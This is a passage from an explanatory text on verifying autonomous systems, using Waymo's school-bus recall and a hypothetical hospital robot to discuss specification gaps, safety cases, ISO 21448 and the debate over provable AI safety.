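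Suppose 20 staff can each answer three requests a minute. A single taxi gets its reply in 20 seconds and passes any test of its behaviour at a dark traffic signal. If 300 taxis ask within the same minute, the staff need five minutes to answer them all, and each taxi is still following its instructions when it waits for a reply. The specification lacks a requirement that covers the fleet and its staff together, such as that each taxi can clear the junction within a minute even if every taxi in the city asks at once.

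Waymo's account supports reading this as a missing requirement, though the company did not describe it that way. It had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new. They had worked in smaller power cuts, and Waymo was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. The account does not rule out that Waymo had a written limit for such a backlog and set it too low. The company planned to give the taxis information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively, and to revise its emergency plans. It did not attribute the backlog to any learned component.

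### Driving past school buses

The law on school buses was explicit before any Waymo taxi broke it. In Texas, drivers who approach a school bus that is displaying its stop signals must stop and remain stopped. With "signals_on" for the flashing red lights or extended stop arm, a simple version for a car that meets such a bus is

G (signals_on implies not pass_bus)

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025 involving a Waymo taxi with no safety operator on board. The taxi came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus and halted. It then drove round the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued down the road past the stop arm on the bus's other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because it thought other such incidents were likely, given that Waymo's fleet was driving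 about two million miles a week.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this type of behaviour to a conflict with another of the company's rules. Its taxis are designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. That feature had existed for some time without causing the problem. A software release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how the taxis predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, a taxi waiting for a school bus sometimes moved off because its software determined that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.

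In simplified form, the additional rule is

G (impeding implies X moving)

A car in front of a bus with its signals on cannot obey both rules if its software also infers that the car is impeding the bus and can move only by passing it. This is a situational conflict, the type of fault that N-Check found in the SLEEC rules. The conflict existed before August, but the earlier prediction method had not triggered it around stopped school buses, so the bus rule would have passed tests that used the old predictions. Waymo has published research on learned models that predict other road users' movements, but the recall report does not specify whether the prediction method Waymo changed was learned.

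### Recalls as revisions

Waymo's engineers identified the conflict in October and updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritised getting out of the way over staying still for a school bus with its signals on. In a rulebook, this would amount to correcting the order of two rules. The update also changed other aspects of the taxis' behaviour around school buses.

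On 2 December, Waymo's safety board decided to conduct a recall, and on 10 December the company filed the report, which covered 3,067 vehicles. No car had to visit a garage, and the repair had already been complete for 23 days when the report was filed. The recall added a public record of the unacceptable behaviour, its explanation and the promised correction, against which a regulator could check later incidents.

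Waymo has revised other behaviour in the same way. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns driving at speed through construction zones on freeways, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns taxis that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. Someone could have written the rule "slow down for floodwater" in good faith, and a car that obeyed it could still lose control in deep water. In the flooding case, unlike the school-bus case, the requirement itself may have needed tightening.

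A recall report defines a fault more narrowly than the public might. The school-bus recall covers taxis that stopped, or began to stop, and then moved off too early. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent a week before the recall, covered any taxi that passed a bus while the bus had its stop arm out or children were getting on or off. It also included buses preparing to load, for example with the stop arm starting to extend. A taxi that passed such a bus without slowing would meet NHTSA's definition but not the recall's.

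The recall may also not have explained every incident. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company about a letter that listed 19 incidents in Austin. Some of those may have had the same cause without leading to a citation that Waymo counted, and others may have had a different cause.

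### Violations after the fix

The Austin school district's buses carry cameras, and district police review the footage before issuing a citation. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, all after the update. The district's total had reached 24 by mid-January, a figure School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* also reports.

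The NTSB reconstructed the January incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It happened in daylight and clear weather, on a dry road. A bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo taxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the taxi moved, and nobody was hurt.

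Correcting the order of the two rules could not have prevented this, because a car that puts the bus rule first will still go if its software accepts the agent's answer that the signals are off. A log that recorded that answer as the truth would show no violation, but the bus's cameras recorded one. A person gave the wrong answer, so no learned model was involved in this step. The NTSB has not yet explained why the taxi requested help or why the agent was wrong.

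Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, compared the taxis with human drivers. Waymo received a tiny share of the more than 7,000 citations the district had issued, but about 98% of the people who received one in the autumn did not receive another. His point is reasonable, because taxis that run the same software should all improve after one citation. But the fleet encounters far more school buses than any single driver does, so repeated citations don't show that it drives worse. A fair comparison would divide the violations by the number of stopped buses encountered, and NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for every vehicle.

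### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and will also look for what caused the incidents after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) identifies the query as RQ26006 and reports that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

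Without that total, "a majority" is hard to interpret. If a fault caused ten violations a month for two months, and a fix then cut the rate by 70%, there would be 20 violations before the fix and 21 over the next seven months of school. Most violations would have happened after the fix, even though it worked fairly well. The same could be true of a fix that achieved little, if schools and taxis operated for longer after it than before.

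Austin's figures do not resolve the question either. Austin had counted 24 violations by mid-January, but 19 of them were already on record by 24 November, a week after the update. The majority NHTSA reported therefore probably includes later incidents, incidents in other cities, or events that only Waymo had recorded.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That record is encouraging if it is complete, but in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman points out that violations may go unrecorded where buses lack enforcement cameras. Schools were also closed for part of the period. A count of the stopped buses that the taxis encountered since March and a review of the taxis' own recordings would be stronger evidence.

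The NTSB is conducting a separate inquiry into the Austin incidents. It has added an incident from 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

Waymo has given a cause for the incidents before the update, but neither agency has yet established one for those that followed. The later incidents look like conformance failures when measured against the law, since the taxis broke a rule that was already in force. Another rule against passing school buses would not help. Investigators have to find out whether the taxis misread the signals, received more wrong answers from staff, or moved for some other reason.

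### From an incident to a regression test

A *regression test* checks that a new version of the software has not brought back an old fault. Engineers typically derive one from an incident as follows.

1. They save the vehicle's log and compare it with an independent record, such as the footage from the bus.
2. They identify the requirement that the vehicle broke. If it broke none, they write the missing one.
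3. They look for the cause and change whatever needs changing, which may be the software, the order of the rules or the instructions to remote staff.
4. They rebuild the situation in a simulator and vary details such as the position of the bus and the traffic around it.
5. They require every later version to pass before release.

Uber's replay of the Tempe recording is a simple example. However, once the new software in a replay brakes earlier than the old software did, the recording no longer shows how other people would have responded, so the simulator has to generate their behaviour.

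A team could test the November update by simulating a stopped bus and having the prediction software report that the taxi is in the bus's way. If the taxi stays where it is, the new rule order works. The software that drove past the bus on 12 January would also pass this test, because the simulation has no remote agent giving a wrong answer about the signals. To cover that case, engineers would have to include the agent in the test and decide what the taxi should do when the agent's answer contradicts its cameras.

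A passing test shows that one fault no longer causes a violation under the simulated conditions, but other faults can cause the same violation. If the prediction software is a learned model, each round of training may also change its output in situations slightly different from the test. The model could pass the recorded case and still fail when the bus is a few metres further away or parked at an angle. A change to predictions in the August release had already made an old feature dangerous around school buses.

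Engineers can make the test less dependent on their explanation of the fault by checking whether the taxi ever passes a simulated bus with its stop arm out, for any reason, rather than whether it ignores a false "impeding" signal. They can vary the lights, the weather, the predictions and the remote agent's replies, and include each type of behaviour in NHTSA's definition. The data that Waymo and the school district collected together on different light patterns and conditions could supply realistic variations. The recall report mentions "successful validation" of the update but does not describe the tests.

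A company can also reduce the danger before it knows the cause by narrowing the operational design domain. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its taxis off the roads on school-day mornings and afternoons, when the buses were running. School Transportation News reports that Waymo declined, citing its continuing improvements. Stopping at those hours would have cost the company business at busy times, but it would have kept the taxis away from most school buses even if the November update had missed the real fault.

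## What a passed check leaves unverified

The simulated school-bus test relied on an assumption about remote staff, and proofs depend on assumptions too. Written out in full, a successful verification of the hospital robot is a conditional claim:

The robot satisfies the rules if it moves as its model predicts, its sensors detect people in time, people behave as assumed, and the robot stays within its operational design domain.

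For example, by the earlier calculation, a robot that starts to brake when a visitor is 1.6 m away stops half a metre from her if she walks at 1.6 m/s. This result covers only the distance at the moment the robot stops, because she can still walk up to it afterwards. The arithmetic is correct, but its numbers depend on the four conditions, and the hospital needs different evidence for each.

### Evidence for each condition

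On a wet floor, the robot might need 0.8 seconds and 0.5 m to stop. The visitor covers 1.28 m in that time, so the two collide even though the proof contains no error. Engineers can measure the stopping distance with a full tray, on a ramp and with worn tyres. The robot could also measure every stop during ordinary work and report when the distance grows. It would have to measure its position against the corridor walls with its scanner, because wheel rotation gives too short a distance when the wheels lock and slide.

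Ceiling cameras can show which people the robot's sensors failed to detect. By the calculation used earlier for test runs, 3,000 independent encounters without a miss would support a miss rate of at most about 0.001. How much a second detector helps depends on whether the two fail independently. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on quantitative safety guarantees, explains that if two components each fail independently once in n uses, they fail together once in n² uses, which is once in a million for n = 1,000. But a dark coat may hide a visitor from both a camera and a laser scanner. If the second detector misses a tenth of the people whom the first one misses, both fail once in 10,000 encounters, a hundred times as often as the independent calculation predicts.

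The assumption about walking speed is harder to support. The hospital can record how fast people move in the corridor, but if one person in 500 exceeds 1.6 m/s and 1,000 people pass the robot each day, the assumption fails about twice a day, probably most often in emergencies. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people by a set of possible behaviours, without deciding which are likely, and requiring the proof to cover the whole set. The hospital's set could include anyone moving in any direction at up to 3 m/s. The robot would then have to brake at 2.3 m instead of 1.6 m, and in a busy corridor it might hardly move. Abeywickrama and colleagues warn that driving depends so closely on what other people do that even the default assumptions may be unclear.

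The operational design domain might be a dry, level, well-lit corridor with no evacuation in progress. The hospital needs evidence about what keeps the robot inside those limits. A link to the fire alarm can signal an evacuation, but a robot without a moisture sensor may drive into a spilled drink. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, monitors check such assumptions during operation, and a backup system follows a smaller set of core rules when an assumption fails. Monitors help only with failures they can detect, so they don't help when the robot's sensors miss a visitor.

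Small doubts about a model also add up over a shift. If a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the real robot satisfies the rule with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

A robot that chooses an action ten times a second takes 288,000 steps in eight hours. If ε is one in a million, the result is about 75%. The true probability may be much higher, since most wrong predictions harm nobody, but the proof alone does not support a higher figure.

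### The missing condition

All four conditions can hold all night while the robot stands across the fire exit. The claim places the policy's traces, P, inside the set that satisfies the rules, L. To place them inside the set that people would accept, A, we have to add a fifth condition:

L ⊆ A

The specification gap has to be empty. Stopping tests and ceiling cameras provide no evidence that it is. Hazard analyses, lists of concerns, reviews of traces and incident reports provide some, but each covers only what somebody has thought of or seen. The condition is easy to overlook because no step in the proof uses it. A team could check every assumption behind its proof and never ask whether the rules were complete.

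### Known and unknown scenarios

Car makers have a standard for this problem, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. These can come from an insufficient specification or from components that perform too poorly, which correspond roughly to the specification gap and to conformance failures. The standard excludes electronic faults and cyberattacks, which other standards cover. It does include remote assistance that can affect a vehicle's decisions, so it covers hazards like the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. The standard is still in its first edition, and ISO lists it as due for revision.

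*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), a study of a program that plans a car's path, gives two examples of an insufficient specification. In the first, a cruise-control system follows too closely because its specification of the following distance is incomplete. In the second, an automated driving system cannot handle unusual motorway signs because its specification omits them.

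ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas, shown here with examples from the hospital.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a nurse walks towards the robot, and tests show that it stops in time | Area 2: a child runs round a corner, and engineers know that the robot cannot stop in time |
| Unknown | Area 4: harmless situations that nobody has considered | Area 3: the robot parks across the fire exit, and nobody has considered where it parks |

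Developers try to shrink both unsafe areas. Discovering a dangerous scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2. Developers then move it to area 1 by changing the system or restricting its use until the risk is acceptable. They cannot measure area 3 directly, because it consists of scenarios they do not know about. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard instead requires them to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios meets criteria they have set, and to set up a process for monitoring vehicles in use.

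Software can search for area 3 scenarios only if it has some way to recognise them. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a program that generates layouts with features such as clutter or narrow passages and runs a navigation system through them in simulation. If the system crosses a safety boundary, the program flags the layout as an area 3 scenario for engineers to deal with. The program's formula places every other layout in area 1, "known safe". If the boundaries covered only distances to people and walls, the program would class a layout as known safe even if a simulated hospital robot blocked the fire exit. A more cautious program would keep layouts with no boundary crossing in a separate group until someone had reviewed them.

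### Arguments with evidence and doubts

UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a *safety case* as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. UL 4600 is an American standard for building and assessing safety cases for vehicles that operate without human supervision. The current edition, the third, added lorries in March 2023.

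For the hospital robot, one branch of a safety case might look like this.

- *Claim*: while the robot is moving in the ward corridor, it stays at least 0.5 m from people.
- *Evidence*: the braking proof, the stopping tests and the comparison with ceiling cameras.
- *Assumptions*: people move at no more than 1.6 m/s, and the floor is dry.
- *Doubts*: nobody has tested the detector on patients lying on trolleys, and every stopping test used new tyres.

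Writing the doubts down gives a reviewer something specific to investigate. The team could add another branch to the argument for the claim that it has identified the important hazards. The missing condition would then be part of the argument, and a reviewer could ask who took part in the hazard analysis and whether the fire officer did.

UL 4600 provides lists of topics for the team to consider. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) cautions that these lists are not exhaustive and that the standard's requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. The standard also applies to an "item" instead of a vehicle, because safety may depend on infrastructure, services and support processes. A team that followed this advice for a driverless taxi would have a reason to examine what happens when hundreds of taxis contact remote staff at once.

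Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a method for assuring the learned parts of a system. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) describes it as six stages that run alongside the development of a component, with later findings feeding back into earlier stages. It covers models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, so the hospital could use it for the robot's person detector, but it doesn't cover a policy that learns by reinforcement. The safety requirements for a model in AMLAS always concern its performance and robustness, such as "detect 99.9% of people within 2 m". A requirement like "do not block the fire exit" has to come from an analysis of the whole robot.

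A safety case can also make limits more precise. *When and How Severely* (2026) builds one for a vision-language-action model that drives a car with noisy sensors. For each of six scenarios, it sets a noise limit and a maximum rate of severe outcomes, and the model passes only if it stays within both. A single noise limit for all six would have been stricter than necessary in four of them. The safety case lists its assumptions, so readers can challenge them, but it covers only the six scenarios chosen for it.

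Chance and colleagues report that some researchers believe nobody can complete the necessary proof for complex, highly automated systems at design time, so checking has to continue during operation. They add that this raises the unsolved problem of how a program should determine whether what it observes is correct.

### Estimating what has not been seen

Incident reports give some indication of how many problems remain unknown. The list of known problems is probably nearly complete if every report describes a familiar one, and far from complete if new ones keep turning up. The Good–Turing estimate quantifies this intuition.

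Suppose the hospital has 40 incident reports about its robots and sorts them into types.

| Type of incident | Reports |
|---|---|
| Stopped in a doorway | 14 |
| Brushed against a trolley | 9 |
| Held up the lift | 6 |
| Startled a visitor | 3 |
| Opened its tray too early | 2 |
| Six other types, including blocking the fire exit | 1 each |

The estimated chance that the next report describes a new type is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of reports:

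6/40 = 15%

This works because each report can be checked against the other 39 as if it were the next to arrive. For 34 of the reports, the same type appears among the others. The remaining six are the only reports of their type, so each would have surprised someone who had read only the rest. If the next report resembles these 40, its chance of being a surprise is about the same, 6 in 40.

The 15% estimate is rough because it comes from only 40 reports, and a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 2% to 28%. It is also a share of reports, not of runs or hours. At one report a week, the hospital should expect a new type in about seven weeks, but the estimate does not show whether it will be a squeaking wheel or a serious injury.

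The method assumes that reports are independent, that conditions stay the same, and that people sort reports into types consistently. All three assumptions are hard to meet with deployed robots.

- Robots that run the same software can fail together. If a power cut leads to 60 more reports of robots stopped in doorways, the estimate falls to 6/100, or 6%, although nobody has learned anything about other hazards.
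- Engineers fix what people report. If they eliminate the doorway and trolley incidents, and the other incidents continue as before, a similar period produces 17 reports with six single types. The estimate rises to 35% although the robot has become safer. A software update can also introduce types that were impossible before, as Waymo's August release did.
- The person who sorts the reports influences the result. If she files the blocked fire exit under "stopped in a doorway", the estimate drops to 5/40, or 12.5%. The hospital also loses its only sign that it needs a rule about fire exits.

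The hospital can reduce these problems by counting a power cut as one incident, starting a new count after each major update, and having two people sort the reports separately. It should also track the number of new types per 1,000 runs, which does not rise just because engineers have fixed common faults.

A harder problem for the Good–Turing estimate is that people have to notice an incident and report it. If the robot blocks the exit only at night and moves before the first shift, nobody reports it. The estimate gives the probability that the next report will describe a new kind of incident, so it leaves out hazards that people never report. For a car maker that has to judge the remaining risk from unknown scenarios under ISO 21448, a low estimate would be useful evidence that new reports will rarely describe new kinds of incident, but it would not show that the scenarios still unknown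 are harmless.

### How much proof can deliver

Researchers disagree about how far mathematical proof can replace this kind of estimate. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone is not enough assurance for AI systems whose failures could be as serious as those of aircraft or nuclear power plants. Testers may miss a failure, and the situations a system faces change over time. They propose "guaranteed safe AI", in which a *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings and a specification states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof that the system satisfies the specification, or a limit on the probability that it fails to, relative to the world model.

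They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Their scale for specifications runs from 0 to 7. A handwritten formula for a limited property, such as the hospital's 0.5 m rule, is at level 3. The rule would move to level 4 if it relied on a neural network to determine what counts as a person. A level 7 specification encodes everything people might want in every context, and this is the only level at which the specification gap would be empty by definition. The paper's example of a household robot is far from level 7. The robot must navigate safely around people and ensure that no harm comes to them, but someone would still have to formalise this requirement, which is in ordinary language.

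In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson replies that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. The proofs did not cover the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor failed. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

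He also points out that companies have invested heavily in self-driving cars and use formal methods for parts of their software, yet no car comes with a proof that it will not crash. At best, he expects guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods. A precise prediction would also require detailed measurements of the starting conditions, which cannot be obtained for people.

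Both sides appeal to structural engineering. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Dickson accepts that engineers' models are useful but insists that they produce estimates, not guarantees. The bridge figures support him, because the failure rate is an observed frequency. They also show that an imperfect model can make structures much safer.

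### Replies to the critics

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the 2024 proposal, concedes that every guarantee is about a model. It argues that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as the outcomes it allows include what actually happens. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Similarly, the corridor model predicts only that a visitor will cover no more than 0.8 m in half a second, not where she will walk, so nobody has to measure her intentions or her starting posture.

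The same reply proposes using a backup controller to make short guarantees useful, much as in the house-search experiment. Engineers then only have to prove that, for the next couple of steps, the backup could still bring the system to safety. This makes Dickson's "short periods" less of an obstacle for the hospital robot, because a proof covering the next second is enough if the robot continually renews it and always has a safe way to stop. Finding such a fallback can be difficult, as the dressing robot and the humanoid showed.

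Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, argues in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers do not have to verify existing systems because they can design new ones to be verifiable. This approach suits a robot's brakes, which engineers can keep separate from the learned policy and simple enough to analyse.

Another commenter answers that proving what a program does is different from proving that it harms nothing else, which first requires someone to list all the ways the rest of the world could be harmed. His example is a program that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database through a series of ordinary requests. The hospital robot's parking is a physical example of the same problem, since driving to a quiet recess and stopping there are both ordinary actions. Better proofs of what the robot does would not show that the recess has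 to stay clear.

The defenders reply that a specification does not need to capture everything people value. They can list the states that a system must not enter in a particular setting, and use AI tools to find surprising consequences of a draft. They also note that anyone affected can inspect an explicit specification. This is an advantage over a reward function, but the fire officer can object to a missing rule only if she notices it is missing.

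The two sides come closest to agreeing about individual people. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the approach is less suitable where the outcome depends on what particular people do and their differences do not average out. It recommends power grids and supply chains as better applications. A robot in a corridor meets people one at a time. Physical limits on movement let engineers bound where a person can be in half a second, but no comparable limit applies to how that person will react. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would construct a model of human psychology that safely covers every possibility. Without such a model, engineers could prove that the robot stays 0.6 m behind a visitor, but not that the visitor won't be frightened.

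Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that safety by specification faces fundamental limits as well as practical ones. One result is that even simplified versions of the problem a system faces in verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. This does not make the problem impossible to solve. Solvers that search for temporal-logic formulas routinely handle NP-complete problems, although they fail on some cases.

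Robot experiments since 2024 have not settled the dispute. The proofs described earlier, such as the one for the underwater vehicle, show that guarantees are achievable for narrow rules and simple surroundings, as the defenders maintain. None of these proofs covers people moving around the robot, which is where Dickson expects proofs to fail. Researchers could learn more by stating a guarantee in advance for a robot in a busy corridor, then using independent cameras to count how often the guarantee's assumptions failed and how often people objected to something the rules allowed.
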